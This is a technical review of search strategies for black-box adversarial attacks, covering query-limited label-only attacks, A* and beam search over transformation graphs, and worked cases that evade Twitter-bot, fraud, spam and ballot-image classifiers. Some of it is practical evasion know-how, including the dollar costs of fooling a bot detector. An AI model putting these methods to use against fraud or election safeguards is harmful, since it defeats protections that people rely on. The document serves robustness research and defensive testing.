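# Search strategies for black-box adversarial attacks: graph-neighbourhood search, beam search and HopSkipJump

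## What a black-box attacker can see, and where the search can start

In a black-box adversarial attack, the attacker can send inputs to a machine-learning model and read its answers but cannot look inside it. The attacker searches for an adversarial example, which is an input changed from some original, within stated limits, so that the model gives a wrong answer or one the attacker chose. Researchers build these attacks largely to measure robustness, and a model tested only against weak attacks can look more robust than it is.

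The standard examples are images. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe how VGG-19, an image-recognition network of that period, can correctly identify a tiger cat but label it a bus after a slight, specific change to the pixel values. Newer models have the same weakness. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows an altered picture of a panda that models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families all describe as a dog. A simpler example, useful below for its small numbers, comes from Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*. They attacked classifiers that take a 40-by-50-pixel grey image of a ballot bubble and decide whether it is blank or filled. They looked for faint marks that make a blank bubble count as a vote.

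Tables and text are different because an attacker may not be able to make arbitrarily small changes to them. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, use a toy detector of Twitter bots whose two inputs are the account's age in days and its number of replies. An attacker can add a reply or wait a day, but can't give the account 40.3 replies. The attacker aims to get the label "not a bot" in as few of these steps as possible.

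### What the model gives away

With white-box access, the attacker has everything, including the network's weights, and can compute the gradient, which is the direction in input space in which the model's score changes fastest. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees only the model's confidence scores or probabilities, which for a ballot bubble are two numbers, one for "blank" and one for "filled". In a decision-based attack (also called hard-label or label-only), the attacker sees only the final label. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, point out that cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often return only the label, which is why so much of the literature treats this most limited kind of access as the realistic one.

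The attacker can also get around this problem by training or obtaining a surrogate model, attacking it with full access, and hoping that the result also fools the real target. Acharya and colleagues count these transfer attacks as a separate kind of black-box access, since the attacker needs some data and their own model in addition to the labels.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a particular wrong label chosen in advance. The two are the same when there are only two labels, as on a ballot, but a targeted attack is much harder on ImageNet, the usual large image benchmark, which has a thousand classes.

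The "stated limits" are usually limits on distortion, the distance between the original and the adversarial example. The two main measures for images are the L2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), and the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel. A result in one norm is little guide to the other, because a change can be within one limit and over the other. Acharya and colleagues set their limits for an imperceptible change to a ballot bubble at 16/255 in L-infinity and 2 in L2, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Changing all 2,000 pixels by 16/255 meets the L-infinity limit exactly but gives an L2 distortion of about 2.8, which is over the limit. Turning a single pixel from white to black gives a distortion of 1 in both norms, which is within the L2 limit but about sixteen times the L-infinity limit.

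### One problem, and why a label says so little about it

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, write the task in a form that fits nearly every attack in this report. Call the original x and a candidate x′. For an untargeted attack, let S(x′) be the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original class. (For a targeted attack, it is the target's score minus the highest score among the rest.) The candidate succeeds when S(x′) is above zero. Let φ(x′) be 1 when it succeeds and −1 when it does not. The attacker then wants to

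minimise d(x′, x) subject to φ(x′) = 1,

where d is the chosen distance. The decision boundary is the set of points where S is zero.

A score-based attacker observes enough to work out S, or something close to it, while a decision-based attacker observes only φ. Suppose "tiger cat" scores 0.90 and "bus", its nearest rival, scores 0.04, so S is −0.86. The attacker darkens a patch of fur, and the scores change to 0.87 and 0.06, which raises S to −0.81. A score-based attacker can see that the change helped and keeps it. A decision-based attacker receives the label "tiger cat" for both images, so it can't tell that the change helped.

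Near the boundary the same kind of answer becomes useful. Take a small step of size δ in a direction u. To a first approximation,

S(x′ + δu) ≈ S(x′) + δ ∇S(x′)·u,

where ∇S is the gradient. If S(x′) is −0.86 and the step can shift S by at most 0.05, the sum is negative whichever way u points, and the label carries no information about direction. If x′ lies on the boundary, S(x′) is zero and only the second term is left. The label then depends on whether u points towards the wrong-label region or away from it. That is a single bit per query, but a bit about the gradient. Xu and colleagues give this as the reason why label-only attacks have to confine their search to a narrow strip around the boundary.

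A query far from the boundary shows the attacker only that the queried point is not adversarial. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, this barely narrows the search unless the attacker can assume something about the shape of the regions.

### Outward from the original, or inward from a mistake

Graph searches and beam searches start at the original and move outward one allowed change at a time until the label flips. Kulynych and colleagues represent the possible changes as a transformation graph, in which each edge is a single change with a cost. Each bot account has up to four neighbours, reached by adding or subtracting one day or one reply. A beam search keeps a fixed number of the best-scoring candidates after each round, and a greedy search keeps only the best one.

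An outward search can pick the "best-scoring" candidate only if it has something other than labels to rank by, because every candidate before the last one still has the correct label. Usually it uses the model's score. In the black-box version of their attack, Kulynych and colleagues therefore let the attacker query the value of the classifier's scoring function as well as its label.

The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump instead start at an input that the model already labels as the attacker wants, however far it is from the original, and move toward the original. For an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues draw each pixel at random between 0 and 255 and discard any image that still gets the original label. For a targeted attack, they start from any image that the model assigns to the target class.

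*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps as now routine. The attack first runs a binary search along the straight line between the original and the starting point. It queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose two ends have different labels, and repeats. If the line has length 40, ten queries locate a crossing of the boundary to within about 0.04. The attack then works at the boundary, where labels are informative, looking for better directions and shrinking the change.

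An inward search starts from a working adversarial example, so if the queries run out, the attacker still has one, but with more distortion than they hoped for. An outward search has no adversarial example until the label flips, though its candidates stay close to the original throughout. Inward search also relies on being able to take a point halfway between two images and get another image. Sentences have no such halfway point, which is probably one reason outward search took hold in text.

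A starting point can also be hard to find. Some newer attacks move only along directions in which every pixel goes up or down by the same amount. Under that restriction, an image of the target class supplies only a direction to try, and the ray in that direction may never enter the target region. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, checked how often it does, using 5,000 originals per dataset and 200 distances along each ray. On ImageNet, about 10% of the directions taken from target-class images reached the target class, against 0.5% of those taken from other images. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the figures were 39% and 21%. Attackers choose this restriction, and the Boundary Attack avoids the difficulty by starting at the target-class image itself.

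### Why attacks are costed in queries

A query is one input sent to the model and one answer received. A query budget is the largest number of queries an attack may make for one original input. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, compare attacks at budgets from 500 to 5,000 queries and count a run as a failure if it has not met the distortion limit within the budget.

Attacks could also be compared by the attacker's computing time, but queries are what the model's owner can charge for, limit and monitor. Chen and colleagues mention all three. Commercial platforms bill per request. When they wrote in 2019, Google's cloud vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, a rate at which 5,000 queries take under three minutes and a million take more than nine hours. A provider can also flag a long run of nearly identical images as fraud. Researchers who test a model's robustness pay the same fees,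 so an attack that needs fewer queries makes their testing cheaper too.

Query counts are also useful to defenders, as Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues explain in *Classifier Evasion*. A proof that any attacker needs an enormous number of queries to evade a classifier with only a small change to the input would be evidence that the classifier is secure. Theorists were looking for such proofs well before anyone attacked deep networks with query counts in mind.

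### The early theory, and where it stops

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many yes-or-no answers a spammer needs from a spam filter to come close to the minimal adversarial cost, which is the lowest cost of any message that gets through. The spammer has an ideal message, a cost for each change to it, one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through.

They answered the question for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. When the features are continuous and the cost is a weighted sum of the absolute changes, an algorithm can find an evasion whose cost is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, for any ε above zero. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of features and in the lengths of the encoded classifier and starting messages. This works because the minimum-cost evasion changes only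 the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. The algorithm changes the blocked message's features one at a time to match the accepted message until the label flips, then measures the other features' weights from a point next to the boundary.

When the features are Boolean (a word is present or absent) and every change costs the same, the guarantee weakens to a factor of 2, again with polynomially many queries. The algorithm starts from the accepted message and undoes changes, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. It never learns the whole classifier, which would be hard because, as Lowd and Meek also prove, deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete.

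The number of queries was polynomial but could still be large. Against a naive Bayes filter, with a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median successful run took 261,000 queries and the worst took about 6.5 million. With lists of 1,000 words, the medians fell to between 9,000 and 25,000 queries, depending on the list and the filter. The median cost of the messages found was at most 17% above the minimum in every setting, and the cost was never more than 50% above it. These figures exclude runs that found no feature able to flip the label, which made up 16% of runs for naive Bayes and 28% for the other filter.

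*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) extended the theory to classifiers that split the input space into two sets, one of them convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of the set stays inside it. Suppose the blocked region is convex and the cost is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. With D features, all inputs up to cost C from the ideal message form a diamond with 2D corners. If the filter blocks every corner, convexity means it also blocks everything between them, so the minimal cost is at least C. If one corner gets through, the minimal cost is at most C. A binary search over C can therefore narrow the range, using at most 2D queries per round. With 100 features, a minimum known to lie between 1 and 16, and a tolerance of 10%, five rounds of at most 200 queries each are enough.

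The exact results depend on the norm and on which side is convex. Write L for the number of binary-search steps.

| Convex region | Cost | Queries for a near-cheapest evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | L1 | on the order of L + √L·D suffice |
| Accepted | L1, L2 or L-infinity | about D⁵ suffice, ignoring logarithmic factors, with high probability |
| Blocked | L2 | at least a^((D−2)/2) in the worst case, where a = (1+ε)²/((1+ε)²−1) |
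| Blocked | L-infinity | exponentially many in D in the worst case, for ε below 1 |

The query counts in the lower half of the table are discouraging for attacks on images, where L2 and L-infinity are the usual measures. For an input the size of a ballot bubble, D is 2,000. An attacker who only wants to come within a factor of two of the smallest L2 change (ε = 1, so a = 4/3) could need more than 10¹²⁴ queries. Even the favourable D⁵ comes to about 3 × 10¹⁶ queries. These are worst cases, and Nelson and colleagues also assume that the attacker can query any point in feature space, which a spammer restricted to real emails cannot do.

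Deep networks fall outside the theory because neither region has to be convex. A network may label all 4,000 corners of the diamond "blank" even though a pocket of "filled" lies between them, so the corner test proves nothing. Nelson and colleagues noted that even a connected region can have many local minima of the cost where a search gets stuck. If the region is in separate pieces, one piece could lie arbitrarily close to the original without any query having hit it. They thought a general guarantee looked impossible for such regions unless the attacker could exploit the classifier's structure. Brendel and colleagues set the earlier label-only methods aside for the same reason. An attack that sees only a deep network's labels can therefore put an upper bound on the distance to the nearest mistake by finding one, but its failures do not establish a lower bound.

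## Candidate inputs as a graph, and searches that find the cheapest change

If an attacker can reach only a limited set of inputs, each at a known cost, a program can check them in order of increasing cost. The first input that fools the model is the cheapest one that does, and if none does, the search has proved that no attacker confined to that set can succeed. Kulynych and colleagues built their framework on this idea and worked mostly on how to avoid checking every input.

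### The transformation graph

Each node of a transformation graph is an input that the attacker could produce. Every edge has a positive cost, and the cost of a path, or sequence of changes, is the sum of its edge costs.

The attack starts at the original input and searches for a node that passes a goal test. The bot detector computes a score f(x), converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and labels the input "bot" when the probability is above 0.5, or equivalently when f(x) > 0. The basic goal is therefore f(x′) ≤ 0. An attacker who wants the model to assign a probability of at least 75% to "not bot" needs σ(f(x′)) ≤ 0.25, so f(x′) must be about −1.1 or lower.

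In the graph, Lowd and Meek's minimal adversarial cost is the cost of the cheapest path from x to any node that passes the test. Because costs are assigned to edges, they can reflect rules that a norm can't express. For example, the graph can allow an attacker to add tweets but not delete them, or assign a higher cost to raising a number than to lowering it.

Someone has to define this graph before the search begins, and the guarantee covers only the changes it includes. If the graph lets an account age one day at a time while real attackers can buy a ten-year-old account, the computed minimum will be too high. There is also no standard way to set the costs. *CaFA* (2025), which proposes an attack on tabular data, lists earlier work that used L2 or L-infinity distance, the number of features changed, and measures based on feature importance.

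### One loop, several searches

Dechter and Pearl (1985), in *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A\**, give a loop that covers most of the searches in this section. The loop keeps candidates waiting to be processed in a queue called OPEN and those already processed in a list called CLOSED.

1. Put the original in OPEN.
2. If OPEN is empty, stop, because no reachable input passes the goal test.
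3. Take the candidate with the lowest rank value out of OPEN and put it in CLOSED.
4. If it passes the goal test, return it.
5. Otherwise expand it: generate all its neighbours, compute their rank values, and add the new ones to OPEN.
6. If a neighbour is already on one of the lists and the new route gives it a lower value, record the new route and value. If it was in CLOSED, move it back to OPEN.
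7. Return to step 2.

The search tests whether a candidate meets the goal when it removes that candidate from the queue, OPEN. If it stopped as soon as it generated a successful input, it could miss a cheaper one still in OPEN.

The rank value can use two quantities. One is g(x), the cost of the path from the original to x. The other is h(x), called the heuristic, which is an estimate of the cost still to go. Different choices of rank value and queue length give different algorithms:

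| Search | Rank value | Queue length | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost | g | unlimited | cheapest change |
| Greedy best-first | h | unlimited | none on cost |
| A* | g + h | unlimited | cheapest change, if h never overestimates |
| Weighted A* | g + εh, with ε above 1 | unlimited | at most ε times the cheapest, if h never overestimates |
| Beam search | any of these | best B candidates | none |
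| Hill climbing | any of these | best candidate only | none |

(The matching table in Kulynych and colleagues has the cost of the last edge where this one has g. The guarantees need the cost of the whole path, which is what Dechter and Pearl use.)

The *Guide* to trickster, the framework's code library, gives a small example. A bot account has 15 tweets and 5 likes, and a toy detector labels an account a bot if it has fewer likes than tweets. Posting a tweet, deleting a tweet and losing a like cost 1 each, while gaining a like costs 10. The cheapest way to evade the detector is to delete ten tweets, which costs 10. Gaining ten likes would also work but would cost 100.

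Uniform-cost search doesn't use the direction of the boundary, so it examines every account it can reach at a cost of 9 or less before any at a cost of 10. If likes can't fall below zero, 84 accounts are within a cost of 9, and many of them have more tweets or fewer likes than the original, so they are further from passing.

For A*, h is the number of tweets minus the number of likes, which is 10 at the start. Deleting a tweet gives g + h = 1 + 9 = 10. Posting a tweet or losing a like gives 1 + 11 = 12, and gaining a like gives 10 + 9 = 19. A* picks the account with 14 tweets, then the one with 13, and so on, expanding ten accounts in all. Greedy best-first search ignores g. It ranks deleting a tweet and gaining a like equally, since both give h = 9, so its final g could be anywhere from 10 to 100 depending on how it breaks ties.

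### How many inputs there are

Kulynych and colleagues use the toy detector based on account age and replies to argue for heuristics. They calculate that with four neighbours per account and at most 30 steps up or down, the graph has at most 4³⁰ nodes, or about 10¹⁸, and that searching them all at one per nanosecond would take 36 years.

That bound is much too loose, because 4³⁰ is the number of 30-step paths, and many paths lead to the same account. Adding a day and then a reply gives the same account as adding a reply and then a day. An account three days older with three more replies can be reached by 20 different six-step paths. If each feature can move at most 30 steps either way, it can take 61 values, so there are 61 × 61 = 3,721 distinct accounts. Checking them all at a nanosecond each takes about four microseconds.

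The smaller number applies because the search keeps a CLOSED list of the accounts it has already processed. It processes each account once, unless it later finds a cheaper path to it. Without the list, a search can process the same account again for every path that leads there, and in this example that repetition makes up nearly all of the 36 years.

Memory doesn't help with the number of features, though. Five features with 61 values each give about 840 million distinct inputs, and ten give 7 × 10¹⁷, so a search that takes a nanosecond per input would again need more than 20 years. The real bot detector in the experiment below has eleven numeric features with up to 20 values each, and six apps that an account either uses or doesn't, which allows up to about 10¹⁶ distinct accounts. Kulynych and colleagues' conclusion from 4³⁰ is right for a detector like this one, even if the toy example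 doesn't show it.

### A distance that never overestimates

*A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced A* and proved that it returns a cheapest path if h is admissible, meaning that h is never more than the true remaining cost. To see why, suppose the cheapest evasion costs 10 and A* is about to return one that costs 12. Some candidate on the way to the cheaper evasion must still be in OPEN, and its g + h is at most 10 because h doesn't overestimate the remaining cost. A* would therefore have taken that candidate first.

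To get an admissible heuristic for a classifier, Kulynych and colleagues ignore the rules of the domain and use the distance from x to the decision boundary in continuous space, where even an account with 40.3 replies is allowed. This distance can't be more than the true cost in the graph, provided that each edge costs at least its length in the chosen norm. The nearest point across the boundary is at least as close as the nearest legal account across it, and a straight line to that account is no longer than a path to it through the graph.

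For a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, the distance has a formula. A change Δ reaches the boundary only if w·Δ = −f(x). Hölder's inequality states that |w·Δ| is at most ‖w‖′‖Δ‖, where ‖w‖′ is the dual norm of the weights, so the shortest possible change has length

h(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖′.

If cost is L1 distance, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight. For L2 it is the L2 norm of the weights, and for L-infinity it is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example with tweets and likes, f is tweets minus likes, so the largest absolute weight is 1, which gave h = 10. The extra cost on likes only raises the true path costs above what h assumes, so h is still a lower bound.

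The distance is also consistent, because a step can't bring the boundary closer by more than the step's cost. Consistency is a stronger property than admissibility. Dechter and Pearl show that with consistent heuristics, no other algorithm with the same information and the same guarantee can safely skip nodes that A* has to expand, apart from ties. With heuristics that are only admissible, no algorithm is best in that sense.

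The formula is still in use. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) applies the L2 version to networks that predict human-readable concepts and then classify from them with a linear layer. It computes the smallest change to the concept values that produces a chosen label. The formula suits categorical features less well. In *URET*, a toolkit for such searches, Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023) object that norms are a poor way to compare categories.

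All of this requires white-box access, because the attacker needs w and b to compute h. For a non-linear model even that isn't enough, since the distance to the boundary usually has no formula and the methods that bound it are slow. Kulynych and colleagues attacked a support vector machine with a curved boundary by replacing w with the gradient of f at x. This approximation can overestimate, so the proof no longer applies. A check with uniform-cost search showed that every adversarial example the attack found was still a cheapest one, but computing the gradients took so long that the search was no faster overall.

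A more recent approach is to train a heuristic not to overestimate. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) does this for sliding-tile puzzles and reports no overestimates on the validation states of the 8-puzzle. Testing a sample of puzzle states is not enough to prove that an attack on a classifier is optimal.

### The Twitter-bot experiment

Kulynych and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model, on 1,160 Twitter accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers each. It was 88% accurate, compared with a random baseline of 65%. They then attacked the 41 accounts it labelled as bots in a test set of 129.

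They sorted the values of each numeric feature into 20 buckets holding roughly equal numbers of accounts. One change moves one feature up or down by one bucket, or adds an app to the list of apps used for posting or removes one from it. The model receives one bit per bucket, so each change turns one bit off and another on. Every edge therefore has an L1 cost of 2, and the number of changes is half the path cost.

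The attacker needed an average of 2.2 changes (standard deviation 1.6) to flip the label and 3.9 (standard deviation 2.7) to reach 75% confidence in "not bot". The classifier's confidence that one account was human rose from 12% to 54% when the attack removed one app from the account's list and moved its number of favourites up by one bucket.

A* expanded up to 32 times fewer nodes than uniform-cost search in the basic attack, and between 2 and 31 times fewer in the high-confidence attack. The savings matter more when the attack needs more changes. With the features listed above, an account that isn't near the end of any scale has 28 neighbours, about 390 accounts two changes away, 3,600 three changes away and 25,000 four changes away. Kulynych and colleagues report that searches for high-confidence examples took up to 100 times longer than searches for basic ones. In a few cases uniform-cost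 search took less time than A* despite expanding more nodes, which they attribute to their Python code.

The heuristic also has to be large enough to be useful. With L1 costs it averaged 2.18, slightly more than the cost of one edge. With L-infinity costs it averaged only 0.059, compared with an edge cost of 1, so the heuristic hardly affected the ranking. The L-infinity and L2 versions still expanded fewer nodes than uniform-cost search but took about as long.

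### Why the continuous measure came out too low

For these accounts, the distance in continuous space, a common measure of robustness, understated the true minimal cost. That cost was up to 26 times higher in the basic attack and up to 486 times higher in the high-confidence attack.

In an invented example, f(x) is 0.3 and the largest absolute weight is 1.5. The continuous L1 distance is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2, which means changing a single bit by 0.2. That would put the account one-fifth in a new bucket while leaving it wholly in its old one. The smallest legal change has an L1 length of 2, ten times as large, because it has to switch one bit off completely and another on. Moving a feature by several buckets widens the gap further. In continuous space, a jump from the first bucket to the tenth has an L1 length of 2, while the path through the graph has nine edges and a total length of 18.

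The maximum ratios probably exaggerate the typical error. An account almost on the boundary has a continuous distance near zero but still needs one whole change, so its ratio can be arbitrarily large. The average error seems smaller, since a mean of 2.2 changes is a path cost of 4.4, about twice the average L1 heuristic of 2.18.

The continuous distance is a valid lower bound on the attacker's cost, so the error never makes a model look more robust than it is. But a defender who relied on this distance could reject an adequate model, or spend effort protecting against accounts that can't exist.

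### Costs in dollars

In a second version of the experiment, Kulynych and colleagues measured the attacker's cost in dollars instead of counting changes. Online services at the time charged about $2 to write a tweet or reply and about $0.025 for a like or retweet. The attacker could change only four features (tweets, replies, likes per tweet and retweets per tweet) and could only increase them. The cost of each edge was the price of the least activity that would move the feature into its new bucket, so the totals are lower bounds on what an attacker would pay.

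| Goal | Accounts with any successful change | Lowest cost | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the label | 70% | $0.02 | $35.70 | $281.60 |
| 75% confidence in "not bot" | 19% | $3.80 | $57.60 | $218.20 |

The highest cost is lower for the harder goal only because fewer accounts could reach it. Eight of the 41 accounts (19%) did, so the averages in that row are rough.

The percentages are perhaps more useful to a defender than the prices. Four features with 20 buckets each give at most 160,000 combinations, few enough for uniform-cost search to check them all, so no purchase of tweets, replies, likes or retweets on this list would have flipped the label for the remaining 30% of accounts. The model had classified most of these accounts as bots with more than about 80% confidence. It may also matter that the dollar version doesn't let the attacker change an account's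 list of apps, because all ten adversarial accounts that Kulynych and colleagues print from the unrestricted version have a changed list.

### Without the model's weights

Uniform-cost search ranks candidates by cost alone and uses the model only for the goal test, so it works in a decision-based attack and still guarantees finding the lowest-cost change. It needs one query for each input it takes from the queue. Based on the counts above, finding an evasion four changes deep in the full bot graph would take at least 4,000 queries and perhaps 28,000, and each further change multiplies the total by about five.

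A linear model is also hard to keep secret from an attacker who can see its scores. Changing one feature at a time shows how much each value adds to f, and for this detector a little over 200 queries would reveal everything A* needs.

Another workaround is to run A* on a surrogate model. Kulynych and colleagues took minimal-change adversarial accounts for the logistic regression and tested them on four other models trained on the same data. The basic ones fooled the two neural networks 38% and 49% of the time, the boosted decision trees 74% of the time and the support vector machine 73% of the time. The high-confidence ones succeeded 84% to 100% of the time. The researchers suspect that the basic ones exploit quirks of a single model, while the high-confidence ones resemble real human accounts. If so, a provably minimal change is a poor choice for transfer, and in any case it is proven minimal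 only for the surrogate.

### Giving up some of the guarantee

Weighted A* multiplies h by ε, which makes the search prefer candidates that look close to the boundary over those with a low cost so far. With ε = 5, the bot search ran about a thousand times faster, although in theory the result could have had five times the minimum cost. For every ε tested up to 10, all the basic adversarial examples had minimal cost, and a few of the high-confidence ones had at most 1.2 times the minimum. *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality* (2019) gives evidence from 568 search problems of other kinds that the bound is often this loose.

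Hill climbing provides no such guarantee. It keeps only the best-ranked candidate, so it needs little memory but can't backtrack from a bad choice. It did as well as weighted A* with ε = 10. Every basic example had minimal cost, and the high-confidence examples had at most 1.2 times the minimum cost.

That result is largely due to the model being linear. In a linear score, the effect of one change doesn't depend on the others, so when all changes cost the same, taking the most helpful one first is usually best. This greedy approach can fail when a feature has to pass through an unhelpful bucket to reach a helpful one. Other models and unequal costs leave more room for error. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) compared a greedy search with uniform-cost search on linear, tree-based and neural models. The median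 greedy attack cost no more than the minimum, but the average was 1.8 times the minimum and a few attacks cost over 100 times as much.

Many black-box attackers have no admissible heuristic and too few queries for uniform-cost search, so they must use a search that may not find the lowest-cost change. Kulynych and colleagues had both problems with their other target, a classifier that uses encrypted traffic to predict which websites a person visits, so they used hill climbing on the model's score.

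## Greedy search among neighbouring inputs

When hill climbing ranks candidates by the model's own score, the best-first loop reduces to four steps:

1. Query the original input and note its score.
2. Query all the neighbours of the current input, or a random sample of them.
3. Move to the neighbour whose score is closest to the wrong label.
4. Stop if the label has flipped or the query budget has run out. Otherwise go back to step 2.

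Greedy search uses a number of queries equal to the neighbours scored per step times the number of steps. A bot account in the Twitter experiment had about 28 neighbours, so an evasion with four changes would take about 112 queries, compared with at least 4,000 for uniform-cost search. But greedy search may fail to find a successful change even where one exists.

### Getting stuck

Suppose a bot detector sorts replies and likes into three buckets each and gives the following (invented) probabilities that an account is a bot. The account starts at the top left and evades the detector if its probability is below 0.5.

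| | Few likes | Some likes | Many likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few replies | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Some replies | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Many replies | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The search can move to an account scoring 0.85 or one scoring 0.80, and it takes the one scoring 0.80. All the neighbours of that account score worse, so it is a local optimum. The evasion at 0.45 was only two changes from the start, but the first change led to the 0.85 account, which looked like the weaker choice. A beam of width two would have kept the 0.85 account and found the evasion.

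The next step depends on the acceptance rule. A search that moves only when the score improves stops at 0.80. Kulynych and colleagues' version moves to the best unvisited neighbour even if it is worse, so it would go on to 0.82, 0.60 and finally 0.45. By then it would have scored all nine accounts, and in a large graph it could continue for a long time without making progress.

Decision trees cause a different problem, which is that small changes to an input may not change its score. If a tree tests only whether an account has more than 20 replies, an account with 15 can add five and keep the same score. The search is then on a plateau, where it has no way to rank these neighbours. Larger steps can help, because moving up one bucket might take the account from 15 replies to 25, which crosses the threshold.

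### Hiding which website a person visits

Kulynych and colleagues used hill climbing to protect the privacy of users who want a traffic classifier to make a mistake. The classifier, a support vector machine for the anonymity network Tor, uses counts of the packets going each way to decide whether a person is visiting a site on a watch list. It was right 97.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

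The user can insert one incoming or outgoing dummy packet between any two existing packets, but can't remove packets without breaking the page. Each insertion has an edge weight of 1. The classifier works on interpolated running totals of packets, so the distance between two feature vectors doesn't correspond to the number of packets added. The heuristic from the previous section is therefore no use here.

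Hill climbing on the classifier's score flipped the label on all 577 traffic traces tested, adding 12 packets on average and 52 at most. The traces averaged 1,750 packets, so the typical overhead was about 0.7%. Following a random path through the graph also flipped nearly all the labels and took 0.3 seconds on average instead of 0.8, but added far more packets. Existing defences added as many as 3,000 packets, and all but one worked on only 70% to 80% of the traces. The comparison favours the search, because it could query the exact classifier it had to fool and see the whole trace before choosing where to insert packets.

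The paper reports running times but not query counts. A trace of 1,750 packets allows about 3,500 insertions, but only about half are distinct, because placing an outgoing packet immediately before or after another outgoing packet gives the same sequence. Scoring every distinct insertion at each of 12 steps would take about 21,000 queries, though a search that finishes in 0.8 seconds may well have scored fewer. That many queries would be a problem for an attacker who pays for each one, but not for a user with a private copy of the classifier.

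### Changes with prices

If changes have different prices, the neighbour with the best score may be a bad buy. Kireev and colleagues therefore rank a move from v to t by

(f(t) − f(v)) / c(v, t),

where f is the model's score for the label the attacker wants and c is the cost of the change. Their algorithm, Universal Greedy, always takes the move with the highest value and discards any candidate whose total cost is over the attacker's limit. The limit can be a fixed budget, or it can depend on what the attack would earn. An attacker who stands to gain $200 and wants at least $50 profit can spend up to $150.

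One move can change a feature to any other allowed value, so a feature never has to pass through an unhelpful bucket to reach a helpful one. However, this gives each input more neighbours. Kireev and colleagues say their searches need thousands of queries to the model.

One of the datasets, IEEE-CIS, contains card transactions that a model labels as fraudulent or benign. The attacker can change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the payment card for $20. Suppose the model gives a transaction a benign score of 0.30, and the three changes would add 0.02, 0.03 and 0.25. The gains per dollar are 0.2, 0.15 and 0.0125, so the algorithm changes the device type, then the email domain, then the card, and reaches 0.60 for $20.30. Changing only the card would have reached 0.55 for $20. Overspending by this little is harmless. In the few attacks that cost over 100 times the minimum,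 the algorithm presumably changed the card when a new device type or email domain would have been enough, since no other prices are that far apart.

For the Twitter data, Kireev and colleagues treat an account's number of followers as its value. Universal Greedy succeeded on 87% of accounts with no limit on cost, but on only 22% when the attacker had to at least break even.

They also tested whether a wider beam would find more evasions. These are the success rates on IEEE-CIS, in per cent, averaged over three models:

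| Beam width | $10 limit | $30 limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.32 | 56.57 | 68.20 |
| 10 | 45.32 | 56.01 | 56.01 |
| 100 | 45.32 | 56.53 | 56.53 |

The paper's text describes the rates as equal to within a percentage point, which is true except for the 68.20. That figure is probably an error or the result of some difference in the run. Changing all three features costs $20.30, so a $30 limit excludes nothing and the last two columns should match, as they do for widths 10 and 100.

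In the other columns, width makes no difference because the search space is small. With a $10 limit, the attacker can change only the device and the email. Even with the card included, every reachable transaction is at most three moves from the original, and a bad first move is easy to reverse. The timings fit this explanation, since width 100 took only about six times as long as width 1 under the $10 limit, which suggests that the longer queue rarely filled up. The Twitter results were equivalent, but the attacker can change few features there too. Width might have mattered on Kireev and colleagues' third dataset, of home-loan applications, which has 28 changeable features, but they left that dataset out of this test to keep the computation manageable.

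### Ranking changes without trying them all

Eykholt and colleagues' toolkit, URET, lets a tester choose three parts of the search separately. The first scores an input, either by the classifier's loss or by how close its features are to a chosen target. The second ranks the possible changes to that input. The third decides which inputs to keep, using either beam search or simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse input but does so less often as it runs.

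Ranking the possible changes uses most of the queries. The brute-force method applies every change and queries the target model with each result. A lookup table stores the average effect of each change on a set of training inputs, which saves queries but doesn't account for the current input. A model trained by reinforcement learning predicts from the current input which change will help.

Eykholt and colleagues compared these methods on a classifier that recognises domain names generated by malware and on several models that approve or reject mortgage applications. For domain names, beam search kept three candidates per round and allowed up to three changes. For mortgages, it kept five candidates and allowed two changes.

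| Ranking method | Domain names: success | Time | Mortgages, random forest: success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23% | 0.09 s | 27% | 0.35 s |
| Brute force | 85% | 0.36 s | 100% | 1.46 s |
| Lookup table | 45% | 0.28 s | 70% | 1.18 s |
| Learned model | 70% | 0.40 s | 86% | 0.04 s |

The learned model was about 35 times faster than brute force on the random forest but slightly slower on domain names. These times exclude training. For domain names, the training data included all the test samples, so the 70% is probably an overestimate.

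The number of queries brute force needs depends largely on the size of the neighbourhood. The seven changeable mortgage features have 22 alternative values between them, so the first step takes 22 queries. Successful attacks on the random forest needed 1.04 changes on average, so one step was usually enough. A ten-character domain name has about 750 neighbours if the attacker can insert, delete or substitute any letter or digit.

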